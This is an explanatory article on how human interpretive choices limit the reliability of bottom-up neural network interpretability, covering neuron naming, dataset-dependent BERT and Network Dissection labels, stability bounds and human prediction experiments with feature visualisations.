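# How human interpretation affects the reliability of bottom-up explanations of neural networks

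## Where human judgement enters bottom-up interpretability

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Nobody writes down the steps the program follows, and interpretability is the field that tries to recover them. In bottom-up interpretability, researchers work out what the smallest pieces of a trained network do, then build a larger account from there, without fixing a theory in advance. At several points, a person has to look at data and decide what it means. These judgements can be wrong or incomplete, and another person might judge the same data differently, which makes any explanation based on them less reliable.

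The smallest piece is usually a neuron, a unit that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function to produce a single number, its activation. A language model computes a new activation for every token (a word or part of a word) in the text. Activations come without labels, so an interpreter runs a large collection of inputs, the probing dataset, through the network and looks at the top-activating examples, the inputs that produced the neuron's highest activations. If they all show dogs, the interpreter writes down "dogs". This short description is an explanation of the neuron, and its faithfulness is how well it matches what the neuron does. In automated interpretability, a language model writes or scores the description instead of a person.

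Not every neuron allows so tidy a description. A polysemantic neuron appears to respond to several unrelated things. The usual hypothesis about why, superposition, is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading them over overlapping directions, a direction being a pattern across many neurons at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a second network that takes a list of N activations, x, and rewrites it as a combination of a few units out of a larger set of M:

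x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_M d_M

Each d is a fixed direction, and nearly all of the a's are zero on any given input. Researchers hope that these units, called latents, are easier to interpret than neurons, but a person or a model still has to read examples and name each latent.

Most language models also contain attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that together carry out a particular task. In an image network, for instance, neurons that detect curves feed neurons that respond to more complex shapes.

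Reading examples shows only what accompanies an activation, so researchers intervene to learn what the activation does. Ablation switches a component off and measures how the output changes. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from another input. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the usual patching procedure as three runs. In the clean run, the model processes an input it gets right, and the researcher saves the activations. In the corrupted run, it processes an input altered to change the answer. The patched run repeats the corrupted input with one saved activation restored. For example, the clean prompt might be "the capital of France is" and the corrupted prompt might ask about Italy instead. If restoring a single component's activation moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information that distinguishes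 the two prompts.

### Bottom-up and top-down

Top-down interpretability instead starts from a concept or operation that people have chosen and looks for where the network represents it. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists techniques ranging from probes (simple classifiers used to detect a concept from the network's activations) to direct manipulation of the network's representations, for example to strengthen honesty. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Batson and colleagues say that bottom-up work, which they call reverse engineering, identifies the roles of given components, while concept-based work identifies components for given roles.

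Researchers use the terms "bottom-up" and "top-down" inconsistently. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) defines mechanistic interpretability as a bottom-up approach, while Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that a "top-down approach" unites its methods. This section distinguishes methods by whether they start with a concept or a component.

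Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, grants that starting with components looks strange when the questions people care about concern whole systems. In *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), he argues for doing so because people are easily misled by neural networks. A researcher who begins with a plausible assumption will tend to find support for it even if it is false, because a network contains a great deal of computation that merely correlates with the assumption. His example is an image model that contains a dog-head detector. In the layer just before that detector, the model has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Together these predict a dog very well, so a probe for dogs will succeed in the earlier layer, and the researcher will report a dog detector one layer too soon.

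Small circuits, on Olah's account, offer protection against this. If a circuit is small enough, a statement about it becomes a matter of mathematical reasoning over the weights, and claims about larger structures could in principle break down into claims about circuits. He calls this an epistemic foundation and compares it to the machine instructions beneath a computer program. Programmers rarely work at that level, but they can go down to it to check something. (He also calls the ideas in the note extremely speculative.)

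### The objection from cognitive neuroscience

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, accept that top-down findings can mislead when their assumptions go untested, but argue that bottom-up work has the same problem. Researchers still decide which component to analyse, at what level of abstraction, which conditions to perturb, and which behaviours to count as responses. The method then relies heavily on a human observer's interpretation of the results. Automated methods carry the same assumptions. A program that describes every neuron in a model relies on the assumption that the neuron is the right unit. If the concepts lie along directions across many neurons, the program will describe thousands of the wrong objects.

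Critics also object that, with no theory to narrow the search, bottom-up researchers begin with small problems in small networks, where the available tools work. The capacities that motivated the research belong to large systems, and the methods may not work there.

Neuroscientists have already had this argument. Some wanted to start from behaviour, break it into computations and then look for those in the brain. Others, including György Buzsáki, wanted to start from the brain, because the everyday words for behaviour are older than neuroscience and may not match any mechanism in it. Olah has a similar worry. The radical form of the bottom-up programme aimed to map all the brain's connections, expecting regularities in the wiring to reveal how cognition works. Vilas and colleagues quote the verdict that such efforts "overpromised and underdelivered", and give two reasons. Parts of the brain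 rarely correspond one to one with the functions they implement, and researchers needed assumptions, stated or not, to narrow a search they could never finish. The complete wiring diagram of the small worm *C. elegans*, which He and colleagues cite, was not enough to explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour.

The analogy is imperfect, because a researcher can record every activation in a network, rerun it at will and change any weight, and no neuroscientist can do that with a brain. But both of those reasons still hold despite the better access, which does not settle Olah's argument either way. His mathematics can establish exactly when a small circuit produces a large number, but not that "snout", the word used in the explanation, is the right word for the inputs that make it do so.

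### Six choices in reading one neuron

*We found an neuron in GPT-2*, an online write-up of an ordinary neuron study, shows where these decisions fall. The study examined how the language model GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". It used activation patching on the neurons of layer 31, one at a time, and measured the gap between the model's raw scores (logits) for the two words. Restoring neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the gap seen on the clean prompt. A search in Neuroscope, an online tool that displays top-activating examples, then showed that the neuron activates most strongly on tokens that come right before "an".

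The investigators first had to choose a *unit* to explain. They chose single neurons, though they could have stayed with whole layers or looked for a direction across several neurons. This choice worked well here. Restoring the entire layer recovered slightly less of the gap (49%), so the layer's other neurons added nothing on balance. But single neurons still leave half of the gap unrecovered. The risk is explaining the wrong object, by mistaking a part for the whole or a mixture for one thing. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to treat the unit itself as a hypothesis. They cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which task information remained readable from the population after the experimenters had excluded every individually selective neuron. Similarly, one language model became well known for a "sentiment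 neuron", but removing it barely affected the model's ability to detect sentiment, according to a later study that Leavitt and Morcos (2020) cite in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*.

Researchers also choose the *inputs*, both the pair of prompts used for patching and the probing dataset. Patching detects only what differs between the prompts. Sharkey and colleagues note that the France and Italy pair reveals which components matter for answering Paris rather than Rome, but misses those that make the answer a city. Similarly, the top-activating examples can only come from text in the dataset. A poor choice of inputs can make an accident of the data look like a property of the neuron. SAEs have the same problem because their latents depend on the training text. SAEs trained on chat-formatted text yielded good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on general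 text mostly did not.

The number of examples a person reads often depends on their patience or on what the tool displays. Neuroscope shows twenty. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, by Oikarinen and Weng, found that a neuron's highest activations account for a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations often look very different. Someone who reads only the top twenty examples therefore risks missing most of what the neuron does. *Curve Detectors*, a study of an image network, examined a neuron over its whole distribution of activations, including how often it fired, how often it fired strongly, and how close it came to firing when it didn't. The study focused on a single curve detector because some of the experiments took considerable manual labour.

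Next someone has to supply a name. "The an-neuron" describes an output, while "fires when the next noun begins with a vowel sound" describes the context, and in much text both would fit. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat finding a component's role as the goal, but a verbal description of that role can claim more than the data can establish. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, construct a case where the choice of name matters. A translation model has a neuron that makes it choose the masculine Spanish article "el", and in the data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the names "doctor" and "male" fit equally well. If "doctor" is right, the model is biased, because it assigns gender by profession. If "male" is right, the neuron only expresses a gender already given in the text. People also tend to use concepts they already have, as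 Sharkey and colleagues warn, and the network may be using an unfamiliar one.

People who name neurons also have to judge *what counts as one concept*. If the top examples for neuron 892 were about picking an apple, waiting an hour and ordering an MRI scan, a reader who sorts texts by topic would see three unrelated things and call the neuron polysemantic. Someone who looks at the next word would see a single concept, because that word is "an" in every example. People can also make the opposite mistake and find a phrase loose enough to cover two unrelated functions. Measuring activations is not enough to determine how broad a single concept can be.

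Finally, researchers must decide *when to stop testing*. Twenty examples and a patching result make a plausible explanation, but stopping there treats a hypothesis as a conclusion, a confusion that Sharkey and colleagues call commonplace in the field. The examples show that "an" follows when the neuron is very active, but not how often "an" follows when the neuron is quiet. The patching result shows that the neuron matters for a particular pair of prompts. Hu and colleagues distinguish this causal relevance from the neuron's causal role, which is what it computes. Interventions can also mislead, because after researchers ablate an attention head, later components sometimes compensate for part of the loss. Vilas and colleagues give an example of stopping early. Researchers had located factual information in the middle layers of a GPT model, but a later study showed that intervening in those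 layers need not edit the facts as expected. Locating the information had not shown what operation the layers performed on it.

### Tests that a wrong explanation would fail

Vilas and colleagues propose a remedy with two parts, one of which is to work at several levels of description together. A similar proposal by He and colleagues, from the same year, illustrates the levels with a cash register. The register performs addition, it does so by adding digits and carrying, and gears or silicon carry out the steps. Findings at each level limit what can be true at the others. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits took part in speech, but they understood what each circuit did only after someone had proposed the computational steps.

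The other part is stricter testing, which begins with an explicit hypothesis. Vilas and colleagues use the example of factual recall, such as completing "the capital of France is" with "Paris". A hypothesis might be that certain middle layers retrieve attributes of the subject using key-value pairs, where a "key" vector detects a pattern in the input and a paired "value" vector outputs associated information. Two predictions follow, either of which could turn out false. Some vectors in the first weight matrix of those layers should respond strongly to the subject, France, and the matching vectors in the second matrix should promote words related to France.

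A prediction is of little use if an untrained network would also satisfy it. Testing a prediction therefore requires a randomised baseline, which means running the same analysis on a network with random weights to see what the method reports when the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment with the same logic. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

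Vilas and colleagues also ask researchers to compare a proposed mechanism with plausible rivals and to use severe tests, an idea they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A severe test is one that a false hypothesis would very probably fail. Researchers therefore need to know how likely their method is to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent. They can check this by trying the method on a system whose design is already known, such as a small network whose weights someone has set by hand to carry out a given program.

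By that standard, the twenty examples for neuron 892 are a weak test, because they fit both "promotes the word *an*" and "registers a coming vowel sound". A more severe test would use sentences where the next noun begins with a vowel sound but the grammar calls for "the" or "some". The neuron should stay inactive on these sentences if the first description is right and activate if the second is.

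Leavitt and Morcos had called for falsifiable work of this kind in 2020. They warned that visual inspection can act as a Rorschach test that reinforces a researcher's biases, and they showed how to strengthen a claim in stages. The claim "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" is too vague to falsify. "If selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist" is falsifiable, but finding such neurons proves little. A better version predicts that ablating selective neurons will lower the network's accuracy. Their strongest version predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on directions across neurons instead, in which case removing such a direction should lower accuracy more.

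The neurons that are easiest to name are not reliably the ones that matter most to a network's performance. Morcos and others found that networks with more class-selective neurons generalised no better, and sometimes worse. Leavitt and Morcos then trained networks under a penalty against this selectivity, and found that performance suffered little and in some cases improved. However, a study of language models found that ablating neurons selective for linguistic features hurt performance more than ablating less selective ones.

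Researchers have been slow to follow this advice. In May 2026, Lee and colleagues were still asking for falsifiable claims. They judged that many mechanistic interpretations fell short, because an intervention on a supposed feature often changes several behaviours at once, or works on one input and fails on a similar one. The tests also don't remove human judgement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards beating a random network as a low bar, since several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well, and a comparison with rivals covers only the rivals that somebody has thought of. Explicit tests do give other people a chance to catch mistakes. The following eight cases show how such checks turned out in practice, beginning with BERT neurons whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset.

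## BERT neurons whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Its base version has twelve layers, each of which turns every token into a list of 768 numbers. Researchers often treat each position in that list as a neuron and name it based on the sentences that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) did this with sentences from four datasets instead of one. The datasets were Quora Question Pairs, which contains questions posted on Quora; QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them; Wikipedia; and the Toronto BookCorpus, a collection of novels.

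The researchers ranked each dataset's sentences by how strongly they activated a neuron, and annotators looked for a pattern among the top-ranked ones. The same neuron could appear to encode one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, describe the concepts that emerged from different datasets as "entirely unrelated".

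Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because a neuron seems to encode a single concept but actually encodes something far more complex.

### Random directions can look meaningful too

A neuron is only one way of scoring a sentence from BERT's 768 numbers. Another is to mix all of them in random proportions. If h is the list of numbers and r is a list of random weights, the score is

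h · r = h₁r₁ + h₂r₂ + … + h₇₆₈r₇₆₈

h · r is a linear combination of the activations h, with weights given by r. Neuron 5 is the special case where r₅ is 1 and every other weight is 0. There is no particular reason to expect a random r to represent a concept, but Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the illusion also arises for linear combinations of activations.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that top-activating examples can support a confident description even of a random direction. A resemblance among those examples isn't evidence that the network uses the direction for anything, so a resemblance among a neuron's top sentences isn't evidence that the network uses the neuron for anything either. Looking for such a resemblance is a weak test of whether a neuron has a meaning of its own, because a neuron without one could pass.

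Top-activating sentences from one dataset can't settle whether BERT's neurons are meaningful, but this doesn't show that they are meaningless. The result may also not fully apply to other kinds of neuron. Shi and colleagues fairly call the BERT units "coordinates", since they are entries in the list of numbers that a layer passes on. Each hidden neuron inside a layer, by contrast, applies a function to its own sum, which makes training more likely to align concepts with individual neurons.

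Even so, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the BERT finding among the reasons most researchers moved away from neurons. Researchers were disputing that move by late 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which argues against the move, still uses the control with random directions.

### Where the patterns came from

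Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the datasets. Any text collection is a narrow slice of the sentences that English allows, and BERT gives each slice its own region of the 768-dimensional space. A little algebra shows why this matters. Let m be the average of h over a dataset, and let d be the difference between a particular sentence and that average, so that h = m + d. Then

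h · r = m · r + d · r

Within one dataset, m · r is the same for every sentence, so it can't affect the ranking. The ranking depends only on d · r, so the top sentences are those at the far edge of that dataset's region in the direction r. A different dataset has a different region, with other sentences at its edge.

BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so sentences that lie close together in the space tend to share a subject or a form. A group taken from one edge of a region will therefore often look coherent, whatever the direction r. For example, if the edge of the Quora region holds questions about exams and the edge of the BookCorpus region holds scenes in which characters say goodbye, someone who reads only the questions will write "exams", and someone who reads only the novels will write "farewells". Each label would correctly describe the sentences that person read, but not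 the neuron.

Annotators can also introduce error, since two people may see different patterns in the same examples. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), a study of image networks, three crowd workers described each neuron. Each worker looked at the neuron's top-activating images and summarised the highlighted regions in one sentence, which took about 30 seconds. The measured agreement between workers varied from network to network. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) then tried to use these sentences to evaluate automated methods, scoring each method by how similar its wording was to the human wording. Describing every neuron with the single word "depictions" scored better than any of the methods. The paper attributes this to noise and disagreement in the human descriptions, and concludes that they are unreliable for this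 kind of evaluation.

People make mistakes even on yes-or-no questions, which are easier than open descriptions. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked nine crowd workers per image whether a concept was present. The workers were wrong about 13% of the time, even though the study deliberately used clear concepts such as "lizard". When a concept is rare, this error rate produces more wrong marks than correct ones. If 10 images out of 1,000 contain a lizard, a single worker will correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others.

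Their remedy is to collect several answers and combine them with Bayes' rule, which accounts for the error rate and how rare the concept is. Suppose the concept appears in 1% of images and two out of three workers say yes. A majority vote would count the concept as present, but Bayes' rule gives only about a 6% probability that it is. If all three say yes, the probability rises to about 75%. This method cut the number of ratings needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about five.

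The method assumes that workers make mistakes independently and that someone knows the correct answers well enough to measure the error rate. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a later version of the paper, acknowledges that some of the reference labels are wrong or ambiguous. Errors are even harder to measure when annotators have to say what ten sentences have in common, because that task has no reference answers.

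### A neuron that was both a pool table and a horse

The problem also appears when a program names the neurons, so better annotators wouldn't have removed it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) named the neurons of an image network trained to recognise scenes. They used Network Dissection, which compares a neuron's activations with objects that people have already marked in the images. They ran it on the same network twice, once with the ADE20k dataset and once with Pascal.

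Neuron 239 was labeled "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal. A label's score is the area where the neuron's strong activations overlap the marked object, divided by the total area the two cover. "Pool table" scored 0.069 and "horse" 0.171, both above the usual threshold of 0.04 for a match. Anyone who had used only one of the datasets would have had no reason to doubt the label.

Of the 123 neurons that passed the threshold on both datasets, 60 had very different names on the two datasets according to the paper's main text, or 69 according to its appendix. Polysemanticity, with each dataset bringing out a different meaning of the same neuron, seems to explain few of these differences. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only 7 of the 69 neurons scored above the threshold for both of their names. Some neurons kept the same name on both datasets, such as neuron 43 ("bed") and neuron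 445 ("car").

Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. These differences reflect choices people made about which images to collect and what to label, before the program ran. The program removes the annotator's judgement about each neuron, but its results still depend on those earlier choices.

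### Checking a reading on several datasets

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing each interpretation on more than one dataset. A researcher can name a neuron's apparent meaning using the first dataset, then rank the sentences in each other dataset by how strongly they activate the neuron and check whether the name still fits. *Position* (2026), which argues that interpretability should study how networks develop during training, calls for similar testing and cites the BERT study as a warning against validating an explanation only on the data distribution it came from.

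It is better to rank each dataset separately than to pool them. The term m · r doesn't affect the ranking within a dataset, but it differs between datasets. In a pooled ranking, a dataset with a high average can therefore fill all the top places, so the reader again sees only one dataset.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that each promote a particular next token, using text from the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets. It reports that each set of top prompts drew on at least two of these datasets, and argues that neurons tied to one token are likely to behave more consistently than the BERT neurons did. That is plausible, but two datasets are a weak test, and the study acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in certain contexts, such as ordinary prose. It left activations below the maximum range to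 future work.

Ramaswamy and colleagues instead advise choosing a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. This suits a claim about what a neuron does on the network's usual inputs. Unfamiliar datasets are a better test of the claim that a neuron detects horses wherever they appear, because they are where that claim is likely to fail.

But no collection of datasets covers every possible input. Baeumel and colleagues measured how close real words come to maximally activating BERT's neurons. They took a random tenth of the neurons in each layer, 924 in all, and searched for the single-token input that would activate each one most. The search could use any combination of numbers, not only those that represent words. The inputs it found produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best word in BERT's vocabulary produced 1.28, or about 3% as much. The inputs also bore little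 resemblance to words. On a scale where identical directions score 1, their average similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, lower than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit".

Nobody can type such an input, so the 3% doesn't mean that researchers miss 97% of what a neuron does in practice. The experiment also used single words, and a whole sentence might activate a neuron more strongly. Still, the experiment shows that a neuron responds to far more than any text collection contains, so a name that fits a neuron on four datasets could still fail on a fifth.

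### Naming a neuron as machine learning in reverse

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) uses mathematics from machine learning theory to analyze how much a researcher can conclude from a single probing dataset. In ordinary training, people supply the labels and the computer searches for a network that matches them. Naming a neuron reverses this, since the network is fixed and the search is for a human concept that matches the neuron. Because both searches use a limited sample, either can find something that fits the sample better than it fits other data.

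Their setup has a neuron f, which gives a number for each input, and a list C of candidate concepts. Each concept c gives the probability that it is present in an input. A similarity score, sim(f, c), measures how well the two match over the whole population of inputs. Researchers can't compute that, so they compute an estimate from n probing inputs and choose the concept with the highest estimate. The main theorem limits how wrong the estimates can be. With probability at least 1 − δ, every concept in the list satisfies

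|estimated sim(f, c) − sim(f, c)| ≤ r(δ/|C|)

Here |C| is the number of concepts, and r is a margin of error that depends on the similarity score and the size of the sample. Dividing δ by |C| allows for the fact that a long list offers more chances for a bad concept to look good by luck. If the score is accuracy, the proportion of inputs on which neuron and concept agree, the margin is

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

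The chosen concept can then fall short of the best one in the list by at most 2r, because the chosen concept may be overrated by up to r and the best one underrated by up to r. With about 1,200 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.023, so the chosen concept is within about 0.05 of the best. Expanding the list to 20,000 concepts raises r only to 0.026. The number of images matters more, and quadrupling it halves r.

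Yan and colleagues guarantee faithfulness in this narrow sense. They assume that the list is finite, the score lies between 0 and 1, and the probing inputs are independent random draws from the population the claim is about. If the right concept isn't in the list, the theorem guarantees only a concept nearly as good as the best of the wrong ones.

A score with a small margin of error can still be a poor one. In one of their simulations, the neuron is active on 5% of inputs and the concept is present in 0.1%. Accuracy converged faster than the other scores, but the true accuracy in that setup is 95% only because most inputs neither activate the neuron nor contain the concept. The overlap score that Network Dissection uses would be about 0.02. Scores that respond to rare concepts need more data. AUROC is the chance that a random input containing the concept activates the neuron more than a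 random input without it. When the concept appears in 0.1% of inputs, the margin of error for AUROC is about 32 times as wide as the one for accuracy.

The simulations otherwise matched the theory. Yan and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial concepts, repeated the search 1,000 times and found that the shortfall shrank in proportion to 1/√n. They also named neurons in a real image network, ResNet-50, using CLIP-Dissect, which relies on a model trained on images and captions. They report that the names became more accurate as the sample grew from 100 images to 50,000. One neuron's name changed from "python" to "sculpture" to "reptiles" and back to "python", but a researcher with only 100 images could not have known that the first name would match the last.

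### How often the same name wins

Yan and colleagues measure stability with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method. They draw images at random from the probing dataset to make a new dataset of the same size, in which some images appear several times and others not at all. They do this 100 times, naming the neuron each time, and count how often each name comes up. They can then report a set of names instead of one, adding the most frequent names first until the set covers at least 95 of the 100 runs.

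They also derive a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right concept. This limit requires the right concept to be in the list and to beat every other concept by some gap Δ. If Δ is large compared with the margin of error, each run is likely to choose correctly, and a concept that wins most runs will end up in the set. When concepts are scored by accuracy, the chance p that a single run goes wrong is at most 2|C|e^(−nΔ²/2). With 1,200 concepts (|C|) and 50,000 images (n), a gap of 0.02 means p is at most about 11%. A gap of 0.01 gives an upper limit far above 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing when two concepts are nearly tied.

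The final step, from p to the whole set, is less secure. The main text and the appendix give different formulas for it, with p and 1 − p swapped. The argument also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images. If those images are unrepresentative, most of the runs can be wrong at the same time.

The measurements don't depend on the theorem. Yan and colleagues ran both naming programs on three image networks and recorded how often the most frequent name came up and how many names it took, on average, to cover 90% of the runs.

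| Network | Network Dissection: top name's share | Names needed | CLIP-Dissect: top name's share | Names needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

On ConvNeXt-Base, the most frequent name from Network Dissection appeared in barely more than a quarter of the runs, so a researcher who ran the program once would usually have reported a name that would have changed with a slightly different sample. Some of this instability may be harmless, because a switch between "plant" and "potted plant" counts as a change of name. Checking for instability adds little time, at least for CLIP-Dissect, where 100 runs took only about 30% longer than one because they shared the slowest computations.

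But resampling only draws from the images a researcher already has. If someone had applied it to neuron 239 using Pascal alone, "horse" might have been the chosen label in all 100 runs, and the result would not have revealed the pool tables in ADE20k. The faithfulness guarantee has the same limitation because it assumes that the probing inputs come from the population of interest, and each dataset in the BERT study came from a different population. The bootstrap can show that a probing dataset is too small to support a name, but testing whether the name holds on other data still requires a second dataset.

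## What people can predict from images that excite a neuron

A name that passes tests on several datasets is still one person's summary of some examples. Researchers can also test what people understand about a neuron without asking them to name it. They show people images that excite the neuron, ask them to predict how it will respond to new images, and compare the predictions with its activations. Unlike crowd ratings of written explanations, this test doesn't depend on whether anyone thinks a description sounds right.

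Most of these experiments use image networks built from channels. A channel applies one small detector at every position in an image. Researchers average its activations over all positions and treat the average as the output of a single neuron.

### Synthetic and natural images

Feature visualisation creates an image that excites a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. A program starts with random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, and adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase it. The program repeats the last two steps, often thousands of times. This method alone tends to produce noisy images, so researchers add rules that favour more natural-looking ones. They may also add a rule that makes several images for the same neuron differ, in case the neuron responds to more than one thing.

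The simpler option is to use the natural images that most excite the neuron, taken from a dataset of photographs such as ImageNet. These can be ambiguous. If a neuron responds to feathers, its top images will mostly show birds, and a viewer can't tell whether the feathers, the beaks or the sky behind them excite it. Feature visualisation could avoid this ambiguity because the program should add only what raises the activation, but the rules people chose to make the pictures presentable may also add structure that has little to do with the neuron.

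### A choice between two images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared synthetic and natural reference images with a forced-choice task. In each trial, a participant sees nine reference images that strongly excite a neuron and nine that excite it least. They also see two new images, the queries, one from the top of the neuron's activation range and one from the bottom. The queries are always photographs, even when the references are synthetic. The participant picks the query they think excites the neuron more, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then sees the correct answer. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

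Ten people took part in the first experiment, which used GoogLeNet, an image network from 2014. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with natural ones. Without reference images, they were close to chance. They were also faster and more confident with natural images, which the researchers had included only as a baseline.

These percentages look more impressive than they are, because half of all guesses are right. Suppose a participant knows the answer in a fraction k of the trials and guesses in the rest. Their accuracy p is then

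p = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2p − 1

On this rough model, an accuracy of 92% means knowing the answer in 84% of trials, and 82% means knowing it in 64%.

A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between laypeople and participants who knew this kind of network. Participants again predicted more accurately from natural images than from synthetic ones (91% versus 72%). They disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and the researchers were often surprised when someone picked the right photograph. Asking people whether a neuron looks meaningful would therefore have given different results from measuring what they could predict.

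Natural reference images may have an advantage when the query images are also natural. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly supposed to cover how a network handles natural images. But people can match whole photographs without knowing which part excites the neuron, and isolating that part was supposed to be the strength of feature visualisation.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested how well people can make such predictions. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a neuron and covered part of each with a plain square. In one copy, they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the neuron more.

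Among the 250 crowd workers who passed the quality checks, accuracy was about 67% with synthetic references and 66% to 67% with the alternatives, including natural images. With no references, it was 60%. A simple rule that chose the copy with the main object less covered scored 63% without any information about the neuron. Most of the participants' accuracy above chance may therefore have come from general habits of looking at pictures. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

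### Nine networks of different sizes

Networks with more neurons or more training data might be easier to interpret, because more neurons could reduce the need for superposition, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by running the forced-choice task on nine networks. They ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, and two on 400 million images from the web.

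The researchers drew 84 neurons at random from each network and collected answers from 30 people per neuron. Each participant completed 40 real trials, plus five with obvious answers to catch people who weren't paying attention. The study gathered more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 participants, and 76,000 responses passed all the quality checks.

With natural references, accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks, and few of the differences between them were statistically significant. Neither more weights nor more training data made neurons easier to read. Accuracy was lower for ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), the newest designs, than for GoogLeNet. Synthetic references helped less than natural ones in all seven networks tested with them. The researchers left out the two transformers because no accepted method of feature visualisation existed for them. One network had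 been trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input. This made its synthetic references more useful, but they still helped less than natural ones.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding when they saw synthetic reference images. Their confident answers were correct more often than their unconfident ones for almost every network when the references were natural images, but for at most two networks when they were synthetic.

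The study can't rule out a small benefit from scale, because the researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. They also measured only the readability of individual neurons, so a larger network could still represent clearer concepts as directions across many neurons.

### Why extreme images make the choice too easy

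All these forced-choice scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which one query excites the neuron about as much as any photograph can and the other about as little. Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder for two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on the larger dataset. They kept the same references but took the strong query from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the neuron's activations and the weak query from the matching percentile at the low end.

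An image at the 99th percentile still excites the neuron more than 99% of images do, but accuracy with natural references dropped sharply at this first step and kept falling at the harder levels. With synthetic references, accuracy fell close to chance when the task was made harder. The neurons whose responses people predicted best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they predicted best in the harder versions, so a high score doesn't identify neurons that people understand in general.

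The harder task could be unfair if a neuron responded to one thing at its highest activations and another at lower ones. The researchers checked for this by plotting the activations of 15 GoogLeNet neurons, and found a single smooth hump for each, with no separate peak at the top. This is weak evidence against the problem, because two kinds of image can produce overlapping activations that form a single hump. Oikarinen and Weng found that inputs behind lower activations often look very different from the top images, which suggests that this happens. If so, the low scores reflect a real change in what the neuron responds to, which people couldn't have learned from the top images.

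Extreme queries also let participants take a shortcut, which Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) identified in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. Suppose a neuron responds to fish scales. The images that excite it most show fish and those that excite it least might show dogs, so a participant can pick the fish without noticing the scales. Participants can also choose by elimination, rejecting the query that resembles the reference images that excite the neuron least.

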